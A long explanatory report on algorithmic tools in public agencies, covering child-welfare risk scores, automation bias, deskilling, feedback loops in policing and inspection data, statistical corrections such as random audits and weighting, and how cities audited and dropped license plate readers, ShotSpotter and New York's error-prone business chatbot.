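In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They add that screeners were not trying to predict the outcomes the tool predicts, and that decisions to investigate can affect those outcomes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes it as ironic that the tool made decisions more complex and left the screeners to reduce its bias.

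### A randomised trial of a similar tool

The Allegheny studies can't show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in another county with a similar tool, which also predicts foster care placement on a scale from 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could consult the score for a random selection of families, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. They were free to disregard it.

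The trial covered 4,681 cases. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a valuable measure here because they don't depend on what the child-protection agency decided to look for.

The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children with the score than without it, so following the score does not explain this result. Their meeting notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed since. With the score, they also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

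Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have alone. The trial didn't test this directly, because letting the tool decide would have been neither legal nor practical. The tool also worked as intended, so the trial shows that staff can use a score well, but not that they would notice a broken one. The tool's developer leads the wider research programme that includes the study, but the researchers registered the trial in advance.

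### When do people follow wrong advice?

Researchers can test whether people catch mistakes by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong, or that conflicts with other evidence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other information contradicted. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

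Two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found no automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this effect of stereotypes. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

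These null results show only that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. People might still defer too much to both.

*‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers and found that they followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these would catch an error that surprised them, but would probably accept one that matched their expectations.

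Other research often does find automation bias, but the participants and tasks matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.)

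This is encouraging for inspectors and caseworkers, who are experts doing their own jobs. But an official with too many cases may have the same reason to hurry as an online worker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

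Under Allegheny's approval rule, a screener could investigate a low-scoring family without asking a supervisor, but she needed approval not to investigate a family with a mandatory label.

### Rare, hard cases and too little practice

Even an official who has enough time may lack practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in industrial plants. Engineers automate the work they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations without the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

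Staff also struggle to stay alert when they only monitor a system. If a benefits system makes one mistake in 200 cases and an official reviews 40 cases a day, she will see about one mistake a week. Almost all her careful checks will find nothing wrong. Staying attentive gets harder as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

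She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same concern about new screeners. Her argument is still influential, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), which applies lessons from aviation to AI assistants, cites it. But it concerns how work is organised and doesn't predict how much skill people will lose or how soon.

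### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

A study of doctors in Poland tried to measure such a loss. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than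 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Centres with the highest detection rates at the start tended to have the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

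Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, no better than their rate before the software arrived. A meta-analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the software on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

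"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for a change that appeared within three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time doesn't explain the change, because the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much over a short period. But that is an equally good reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The researchers also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI's help, which fits the timing better.

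Specialists disagree about how worrying the result is. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, by Okumura and others, presents that study's results as reassuring.

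City staff such as housing inspectors and caseworkers could lose less skill than the Polish endoscopists did, or considerably more. Endoscopists practise one visual skill many times a day, and a laboratory can tell them whether the growth they removed was an adenoma. City officials make more varied judgments and often never learn the outcome. The Polish doctors also continued to work without AI on some days, whereas staff in an office that relies on software every day get no such practice.

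The same concern now extends to public servants who use generative AI for writing and analysis. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, by a group of master's students, includes first drafts and data cleaning in the routine work that junior staff learn from. The students found that few public bodies seem to monitor whether skills are declining. They recommend that staff work on a problem themselves before seeing the AI's answer. The piece does not measure what staff can still do without AI.

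### When the file agrees with the score

In Allegheny, screeners could check a wrong score against correct records. A feedback loop takes away this check, because the system has influenced what the records contain.

Suppose a careful clerk in the invented inspection office wants to check why a building in Mill has a high score. She finds a long list of violations in its file, and an almost empty file for a low-scoring building in Harbour. Both files seem to support the software's judgment, but they reflect the same visits that produced the scores, so they can't serve as an independent check.

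Skill can't overcome this if she has only the file. If Harbour has 100 dangerous buildings with low scores and inspectors have visited only ten, she can identify at most ten from the inspection records, however much time or authority she has.

An official who reviews the Greens' case will find two earlier investigations on file. If the summary lists only "two previous investigations", they look like a reason for concern. If it also records that both found nothing and followed reports from the same angry neighbour, she has grounds to override the score.

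The pattern of overrides in Allegheny suggests that scores that are too high are likely to remain uncorrected. Screeners often noticed when a score was too low, an error that retraining has more trouble correcting. They were worse at noticing when a score was too high, the kind of error that kept adding to the Greens' points.

A loop can also shape the reviewer's intuition. An inspector who has spent five years mostly in Mill has seen many violations there and few in Harbour. If she resembles the Dutch police officers, she will follow the software when it sends her to Mill because that matches her experience. But the software's earlier schedules determined where she gained that experience.

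## Which changes to data and method can break the loop?

If the software's schedules have shaped both a city's records and its inspectors' experience, the city has to change how it collects or uses its data. The cheapest change is to reanalyze the records it already has.

### Weighting findings by the chance of a visit

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either of two areas, and the software sends officers to area A on 90% of days and to area B on the rest. After 1,000 days, 900 patrols in A have produced 90 discoveries and 100 patrols in B have produced ten. Inverse-probability weighting divides each count by the chance of a visit, so discoveries in the less visited area count for more. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Statisticians have long used this method in surveys where some people are more likely to be selected than others.

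Ensign and colleagues get the same balance by discarding records. After each discovery, their program draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if that ball belongs to the other area. If 90% of the balls are A's, it keeps about nine of A's 90 discoveries and nine of B's ten. In general, if A's share of the urn is x, the chances of adding a record on a given day are:

- for A: x · rateA · (1 − x)
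- for B: (1 − x) · rateB · x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in proportion to the crime rates, however uneven the urn's contents are. The method discards 82 of the 100 discoveries in this example, but a city can use it without access to the software's code because it only filters the input data.

In the simulations with Oakland's records, this correction stopped the busiest area's share from drifting towards 100%, and it appeared to settle at the right value in both pairings. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input the same way, its predictions varied around the right shares but were still noisy.

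The filter must not remove calls from residents. If areas A and B each produced 100 calls and the program discarded 90% of A's and 10% of B's, the file would contain 10 calls from A and 90 from B, and would overstate B's share of incidents instead of A's. A department like Plainfield's, whose records don't show who found an incident, couldn't apply the correction properly.

The correction also requires the department to assign patrols by chance, as in the urn model, and officers to follow those assignments. In PredPol's normal use, as Ensign and colleagues describe it, officers go each day to the areas with the highest predictions. An area below the cutoff then has no chance of a visit, so changing the input isn't enough.

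Finally, the correction assumes accurate records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that if discovered and reported incidents don't follow the true crime rates, the loop remains but their solution might stop working. If crime is equally common in both areas but officers record a crime on 15% of patrols in A and 10% in B, the corrected urn will settle at 60% for A.

### Small chances and no chance

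In the earlier housing example, inspectors never entered the terraces, so weighting can't help there. Weighting is also unreliable when the chance of a visit is small. Suppose Harbour has 1,000 low-scoring buildings, 200 of them with violations, and the office visits ten at random. Each building found with violations then counts as 100. The office would find none about 11% of the time and conclude that Harbour has no problem. It is about as likely to find four or more, which would put the estimate at 400 or higher.

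*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) discusses the same difficulty with medical tests. The variance of a weighted estimate can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)), where η is the smallest chance of being tested, so reducing that chance from 10% to 1% can increase the variance about ninefold. Using a cutoff to decide whom to test is especially troublesome because it leaves whole groups untested.

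Their alternative uses information about why someone was tested. In the invented office, the depot's address affected which buildings inspectors visited but not the condition of the buildings, so it helps to separate the choice of buildings from their condition. The method fills in estimated outcomes for untested patients, retrains the model with them and repeats. In each round, it lowers the estimates for untested patients who resemble the patients doctors usually test. This counteracts a bias in models trained on such records, which tend to rate often-tested groups as sicker. In tests on artificial data and hospital sepsis records, the method reduced differences in performance between groups without making the model less accurate overall. But it also can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested.

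### What a random check costs

An inspection office can get the missing information only by visiting buildings. Suppose it makes 2,000 inspections a year, and 20% of all buildings have a violation. If it picks the buildings for 100 of those inspections at random, the standard error of its estimate of the citywide rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or about 8 points.

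These checks find fewer violations than targeted visits do. If the software's choices have violations 40% of the time, 2,000 targeted visits find 800, and each random check in place of a targeted one loses 0.2 violations on average:

| Random checks | Margin for the city | Margin for each of ten neighbourhoods | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8 points | ±25 points | 20 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±12 points | 80 |
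| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±8 points | 200 |

The last column probably overstates the drop in violations found, because the office would give up its least promising targeted visits first. If those visits would have found violations only 30% of the time, 100 random checks would mean ten fewer violations found instead of 20. Tenants would still live with those hazards for longer.

The third column shows a bigger problem for anyone worried about Harbour. If ten checks in a neighbourhood found two violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Combining five years of checks reduces the margin of error to about 11 points, but mixes old conditions with new ones. Measuring the rate in each of ten neighbourhoods as precisely as 100 checks measure it for the whole city would take half of the annual budget.

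An office can do better by asking a narrower question and making all 100 random checks among buildings that the software rates as safe. If it finds no violations, the rate among those buildings is probably below 3%. If it finds 20, the software is missing many violations. Neither result shows which neighbourhood has the problem.

### Public agencies that choose at random

Seattle selects some rental properties for inspection at random. The city previously relied on renters to report problems, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle apartments, rental homes subject to random inspections*, which described a plan to inspect 2,000 properties in the first year and 6,000 a year after that. The Tenants Union told renters that the city would choose at least 10% of properties at random, starting in 2015. The city now says on its *Rental Registration & Inspection Ordinance* page that it will inspect every registered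 property at least once every five to ten years.

The City of Seattle tells owners in its guidance that it may choose properties because of past violations as well as at random. To estimate how common violations are, it would therefore have to record why it chose each property. Owners get at least 60 days' notice, which gives them time to make repairs. That is good for tenants, but the results may understate how many violations exist at other times. None of these accounts mentions a scoring system that learns from the results, so Seattle is evidence that a city can run random inspections, but not that such inspections have repaired a loop.

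*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US tax service, the IRS, uses roughly 15,000 random audits a year to estimate unpaid tax and to train a model that helps select people for ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't train the model on the results of those ordinary audits, so the model's selections don't shape its training data.

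Keeping two programmes is expensive, so Henderson and colleagues tested whether one could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used different methods to choose 600 a year. The results became available a year late, as often happens in practice. One method, adaptive bin sampling, groups tax returns with similar predictions and gives groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection. It then picks returns at random within the chosen group. Every return's chance of selection is known, so the IRS can weight the results.

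| How the 600 audits were chosen | Tax found over nine years | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread between runs | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

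The differences in tax found between the last three methods are within the range of chance, so a small amount of randomness barely reduced the tax found. It also removed more than half of the average error.

The 0.4% is only an average over 20 runs, though, and the runs vary so much that a single estimate would typically miss by about 31%. The typical miss for "highest predictions only" is about 19%, counting both error and spread. Bin sampling is more valuable to an agency that can average over many years, because its errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias does not. Henderson and colleagues prefer it because public agencies often need unbiased estimates. Giving every group a minimum chance of selection could also reduce the spread, but it would find somewhat less tax.

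Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show why an insurer that always investigates the highest-scoring claim can learn so little. In their simulation, fraud depended on two characteristics, each with a true weight of 1, and the insurer began by guessing 2 and 1. The highest-scoring claim always had both characteristics at their maximum, so investigating it revealed their combined effect but not how much each contributed. As a result, after 1,000 investigations the insurer's estimates had settled on the wrong values. When it instead chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores, its estimates settled on the right ones.

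This was an artificial example, and Revelas and colleagues leave to later work the proof that their method always learns correctly. They also note that comparing methods on real claims would require a sample that had been chosen at random and investigated. Henderson and colleagues could make their comparison because the IRS already had such a sample.

### Who bears the cost, and who draws the sample

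In the table above, more than half of the fully random audits found almost nothing. Critics object that random audits burden people who followed the rules, and Henderson and colleagues note that such audits can make people less willing to comply in future. The case for random checks is therefore much weaker in welfare and child protection, where an investigation is far more intrusive than a restaurant inspection. An agency could still have a specialist review randomly chosen files that are already open, without contacting the family. That would reveal errors in the paperwork but not unrecorded harm.

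A random sample can also lose its value if the organisation being checked controls it. *Don't look now* (2026) analyses an American rule that requires water systems to check a random subset of the pipes they have recorded as lead-free. The water system draws the sample itself, and nobody outside can repeat the draw. If it can't access an address, it picks another at random, which allows it to replace an address it would rather not dig up. It can also exempt pipes by inspecting their exterior first, although that inspection can't detect a lead lining.

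The paper gives a simple formula for the uncertainty caused by missed inspections. If inspectors examine a share c of the sample and find a problem in a share r of those cases, the true share of the sample with a problem lies between cr and cr + 1 − c. Suppose an office draws 100 buildings, inspects 80 and finds violations in 16. Even before accounting for sampling error, the violation rate in the sample could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, because none or all of the other 20 buildings might have violations. Sending inspectors back to buildings they couldn't enter may therefore improve the estimate more than adding new addresses.

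### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method, robust retraining, for agencies that apply a cutoff and can't observe everyone below it. The method uses the real outcome for each examined case. For each unexamined case, it needs a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the outcome. It then penalises the model approximately as if the true probability were whichever bound makes the model's prediction look worse.

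Every tower and terrace in the example has a violation, but ordinary retraining gave a tower a 99.3% chance of one and a terrace 0.7%. If the office admits that it knows nothing about terraces and sets their bounds at 0 and 1, the robust formula gives about 53% and 47%. These are close to the 50% that this very simple model would give both with complete data. The formula removes the model's false confidence, but 47% is still below the office's cutoff, so inspectors still don't visit terraces and collect the evidence that would correct the model.

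Its mathematical guarantee is also limited. Suppose each round of retraining with complete data would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η, where η is below one. Suppose also that the robust method's result differs from the complete-data result by at most κ in any round. In the long run, the robust model then stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. That limit is 2κ when η = 0.5 and 10κ when η = 0.9. The theorem doesn't prove that the robust model converges, so it might keep moving within that distance. As with the landlords, the stable model isn't necessarily a good one.

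One way to narrow the bounds, and so make κ smaller, is to assume that similar cases have similar risks. If one unit of difference between two buildings can change the risk by at most 15 points, and inspected buildings of a certain type have violations 30% of the time, an uninspected building one unit away must have a risk between 15% and 45%. The right limit is hard to find because nobody can learn it from examined cases alone when a cutoff decides who is examined. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using expert judgment or random checks. With 2,000 randomly accepted cases, their cautious estimate of a true limit of 0.15 averaged 0.287, and even with 10,000 it averaged 0.207. The office in the earlier example would spend its whole annual budget on the smaller sample.

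They tested the method only on simulated lending. It came closer to the complete-data model than the alternatives they tried, including the method from Chang and Wiens, even with the limit of 0.287. A weighting-based method failed badly, probably because rejected applicants had no chance of a loan. The researchers had credit scores for every applicant and 100,000 applicants per round. The bounds would be much wider for a city with incomplete building records and a few thousand inspections, and nobody has yet shown how well the method works there.

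### Simpler changes to the records

An office can add one extra field to record why each visit took place: the score, a complaint, a random draw or an inspector's own choice. Analysts can then separate discovered incidents from reported ones, weight the discovered incidents, and adjust the reported ones for under-reporting, for instance with the duplicate-report method from New York. They can also train a model on reports alone, although this leaves reporting gaps like those in Bogotá and won't work for problems that residents can't see.

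Another simple change is to remove variables that record what staff did, such as Chicago's inspector groups or the Greens' two investigations that found nothing. Removing them stops one official's strictness or one neighbour's anger from directly raising the next score. However, other variables may partly replace the removed ones, and the outcome the model predicts may still depend on who made the visit. The city should keep the details removed from the score on file, because Chang and Wiens's method relies on information about who gets examined, and a city couldn't find out how much its inspectors differ if it had deleted their identities.

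### Simulating the system before using it

A city can test for a loop before it affects anyone. Analysts simulate a version of the city in which they know the true rates, start the system with the city's real records, and run it for several simulated years, adding its own findings to the records as it goes. They then repeat the run without adding the findings. If the system keeps sending most visits to Mill even though the true rates are equal, it has failed a test that is far easier than real conditions.

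The simulation should use the city's own data and run for longer than a typical pilot, because the Baltimore results varied by type of crime and over time. Analysts should also vary how often residents report problems and how strictly staff record them, because these assumptions can determine the result.

Passing a test in simulation is weaker evidence than failing one, because a simulation contains only the behaviour its programmers thought of. Few would have programmed officers who ignore the forecasts, as Plainfield's did. The simulation becomes more realistic when programmers use results from random checks and advice from staff who know how people will respond to the schedule.

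The methods address different routes back into the data and require different skills:

| Change | Route it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Skill the city needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting or discarding discoveries | Uneven visits | Places with no chance of a visit, biased recording | A statistician, and managers who can make staff follow a random schedule |
| Random checks | Uneven visits; repeated checks also show changes in behaviour | Biased recording, small neighbourhoods | Someone to draw the sample independently, and inspectors who follow the same procedure everywhere |
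| Robust retraining | Missing outcomes below a cutoff | The schedule itself, biased recording | A machine-learning specialist, and experts who can set credible bounds |
| Separating discovered and reported incidents | Extra visits that add to the count | Under-reporting | Staff who record the reason for each visit reliably |
| Removing variables about staff | Discretion that feeds directly into scores | Stand-in variables, biased outcomes | Someone who knows how staff filled in each field |
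| Simulation | Any route that the analysts include | The loop itself, which it can only reveal | A programmer, and staff who know how the work is really done |

Biased recording appears so often in the table because most of these methods correct which cases are recorded, not what officials write about them. To measure this bias, an office could send two inspectors separately to the same randomly chosen buildings without telling either the score. If inspectors who do know the score cite loose handrails in Mill that these two let pass, the office has found an error that reweighting its old records would not have revealed.

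## How have cities found errors and stopped or repaired systems?

Few cities deliberately look for their own mistakes, for example by sending two inspectors to the same building. More often, an official from outside the department finds them by asking for its files, or a reporter finds them by testing the system. Whether the city then fixes them depends on its records, its contracts and whether its staff can do the job another way.

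Two well-documented cases from California involve automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates, compares them with a "hot list" of vehicles police are looking for, and alerts police when one matches.

### Correct plates and outdated records in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examines what happened after alerts in August and September 2025. The police department's cameras read more than 210 million plates in those two months. Officers can record their response to an alert in the software for the readers inside patrol cars, made by Axon, but not in the software for the roof-mounted cameras. The analysis of outcomes therefore covers only the in-car alerts. There were about 50,000 of these, for 5,911 different plates:

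| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers took no action, or selected nothing | 4,575 |
| The recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Officers recovered a stolen vehicle | 337 |
| The plate matched, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| A stop led to an arrest | 68 |

The categories add up to more than 5,911, and the inspector general warns that the data are incomplete and not fully accurate. When several patrol cars came to the same scene, each could log a different outcome for the same vehicle.

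News coverage focused on the 161 alerts. CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* described them as traffic stops. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* added the 161 alerts to the 337 recoveries and presented the alerts' share of the total, 32.3%, as the error rate of Flock Safety, another of the city's suppliers. The audit supports neither version. It does not report how many of the 161 alerts led to stops, and the alerts came from Axon's cameras, which had read the plates correctly.

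The 32.3% figure is also based on selective labels. The 498 alerts cover only about 8% of the plates, and officers recorded no action for most of the others. If officers mainly followed up the alerts that looked most promising, outdated records may be more common among the rest.

The errors came from the hot lists. A car stays in California's state database until the agency that entered it removes it, so an owner who has recovered her car can still set off an alert. Such an alert can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to an arrest, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which usually involve calling for backup and drawing their weapons.

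404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the police department blamed late updates outside its control, such as those from other agencies or vehicle owners. That may be largely right, but the department has its own unit to enter and remove the vehicles it reports stolen, and the audit does not break down the 161 alerts by the agency responsible. The department's manual hot-list entries expire after three days, while the county sheriff's do not expire automatically. A time limit limits how long an error lasts, but it also takes cars off the list while they are still missing.

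### The end of the Flock agreement

The department's three-year agreement with Flock expired on 11 July 2026, the day after the date on the audit, and the department did not renew it. Officials cited data ownership, privacy and security, not the mistaken alerts. KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026) reports that they had sent Flock draft terms in May and received no feedback for two months. The day before the agreement expired, Flock delivered a letter of intent, which a police commander called encouraging but unenforceable. Flock attributed the decision not to renew to "misconceptions".

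The contracts with Axon and Motorola, the other suppliers, remained active. Los Angeles therefore stopped using one company's cameras but left in place the known source of the 161 alerts, which was outdated records matched by another company's cameras. The Police Commission adopted the inspector general's three recommendations: to suspend new cameras and contracts until the city had consulted the public and reviewed its suppliers, to audit access to the data every year, and to document stops that follow an alert. None requires anyone to update the hot lists faster, although better records of stops would show how often the problem occurs.

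Axon gained from Flock's departure, but only after a delay. In early October, the city council voted 10 to 4 to send a ten-year, $235 million Axon contract back to the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* (2026). By the end of the month, Axon had secured the contract, and the council had approved a pilot with hundreds of its readers on streetlights. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026) adds that a new police policy gives the department complete ownership of the data and restricts sharing. Those terms address the dispute with Flock, but not the problem of a recovered car remaining on a hot list.

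### Misread plates in Roseville

The police department in Roseville, a city near Sacramento, analysed 1,427 alerts from Flock cameras about stolen vehicles or felonies in 2023 and 2024. It found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%.

Even when cameras read most plates correctly, 71% of their alerts can be wrong. Suppose a million cars pass the cameras, 420 of them are on the hot list, and the software reads 95% of plates correctly. It will recognise about 400 of the wanted cars and misread about 50,000 of the others. If one in 50 of those misreadings matches a plate on the list, police will get 1,000 false alerts and 400 correct ones, so 71% of the alerts will be wrong. Only one in 1,000 of the cars that aren't on the list causes a false alert, but these cars outnumber the wanted ones by more than 2,000 to one.

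A 29% chance that the car is wanted is a poor reason to stop someone at gunpoint. An alert that is probably wrong can still be informative, as with the cases that New York's child-protection model flags.

Flock replied that its cameras correctly read more than 96% of characters in optimal conditions. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a public relations firm's analysis, notes that this figure measures accuracy for characters, not whole plates. If a plate has seven characters and errors are independent, 96% accuracy per character means that only about 75% of plates are read fully correctly. Flock also said that Roseville used older hardware and had mounted its cameras higher and farther from the cars than Flock recommends. The city had pointed the cameras only at the backs of vehicles to avoid photographing faces, and this privacy measure may have made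 the readings less accurate.

Flock says its cameras have improved significantly since then. The police disputed this, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. The Davis Vanguard reports that the department's figures for 2025 and 2026 are too incomplete to settle the question. In one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong.

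Roseville reports that none of the misreadings led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer then has to see the plate and read it back to the dispatcher. Checking the photograph catches misreadings like Roseville's, but not the errors found in Los Angeles, where the plates matched. The call to the other agency could catch outdated records if that agency knows its record is out of date.

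The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collected 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers contributed to police stopping, detaining or jailing innocent people. Officers drew their guns in nearly two thirds of the cases. Machines caused about a third of the mistakes, and people caused the rest by entering wrong information or misinterpreting the data. The institute represents residents who are suing over plate readers. Its cases come from news reports and court records, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

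Roseville still uses the cameras, which its police say have helped solve crimes. Staff have reported problems to Flock dozens of times and meet with the company twice a month. The department noticed the error, measured it and protected drivers from it, but could not repair the software because it belongs to Flock.

The errors in both cities persisted, but nobody has shown that they reinforced themselves. One Roseville driver's license plate set off at least six false alerts because the software kept misreading a 9 as an 8, but no alert made the next one more likely. In Los Angeles, an alert does not add a plate to the hot list, and the inspector general reports that the department does not use plate data to forecast crime.

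### Chicago's gunshot detectors

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates loud bangs. The company's staff alert the police if they decide a sound was probably a gunshot. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General compared 50,176 alerts with police records from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of the alerts, or 9.1%. Earlier in 2021, the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation that opposed the system, had found a similar result in city data.

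The inspector general measured what the alerts led to, not how accurately the microphones recognised gunfire, so some of the remaining 91% may have been responses to real gunfire. As the company argued, a person can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, without hitting anyone or dropping a cartridge case where an officer will find it. The police department said that the system brought officers to shootings that nobody had reported.

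The inspector general also found a possible feedback loop. Some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. Such a stop can lead to a discovered incident, such as drug possession, in a neighbourhood the city had chosen for the microphones. The inspector general did not trace whether these incidents influenced later patrols or sensor placement, so this is evidence of only one link in the loop.

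Chicago kept using ShotSpotter for three years after the audit. The city had already extended the contract, and the police continued to defend the system. Brandon Johnson promised to drop it when he ran for mayor in 2023, and in February 2024 he announced that he would not renew the contract. Most of the city council voted to keep the system, but police stopped using it in September 2024. Police could still learn about shootings from 911 calls, but not about those that nobody reported. The city later asked companies to suggest other technology.

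### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about local rules. The following March, The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. For example, the chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash.

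The reporters could check the chatbot without its code or logs by typing in a question and comparing the answer with the law. Families whom New York's child-protection agency selects for extra review can't check their scores this way, because they don't see them and there is no published right answer to compare them with.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but defended the chatbot as a pilot. The city kept it online and strengthened the warnings to users. This left business owners to check the answers, though they had presumably asked because they did not know the rules. In January 2026, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the project, which he called unusable and said cost about half a million dollars. Ending it would not interrupt an essential service, because city staff and websites still provided the same information. As with the plate readers, the known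 problem was persistent error, and the reporting did not show that the chatbot learned from its own wrong answers.

### What made correction possible

An outside auditor can find only what someone has recorded. The most useful record came from Oak Park, Illinois, where an oversight board published the outcomes of stops prompted by alerts from Flock cameras. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver in a third or more of these stops because of data problems, according to the Institute for Justice. The board concluded in 2025 that the cameras had not played a meaningful role in any investigation, and Oak Park ended its contract that August. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a record of "no action taken" could mean either that an officer had decided to do nothing or that the officer had forgotten to fill in the form.

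Cities can use access logs to find out who used a system, but not whether its output was right. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reports that Dayton, Ohio, had required approval for any sharing of license plate data outside its police department. A police commander turned on automatic sharing without creating the approval procedure. His successor noticed the wide access in October 2025. Logs showed that outside agencies had made about 7,100 searches for immigration-related reasons that could have included Dayton's cameras. The city could not determine how many of them had returned data from Dayton. It suspended the fixed cameras in May 2026, and workers later covered them with black bags because residents worried that the cameras were still recording.

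Internal checks can also find problems. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), an audit by the city's police department found that federal agencies had accessed the city's data in 2024. News coverage and a newspaper's records request came during the audit, so it is unclear what the department would have disclosed without them.

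Cities also need set times when officials must decide whether to keep a system. An expiring contract forces that decision, because the system ends unless officials act. San Diego has a stronger arrangement, in which the council reviews the city's surveillance technologies every year and can withdraw permission for any of them. In November 2026, it unanimously withdrew permission for police to use Flock's license plate readers, five months after a majority had voted to keep the contract. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) explains that the council brought the review forward after news that police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police deny any misuse and say the cameras have helped solve 941 cases since 2023.

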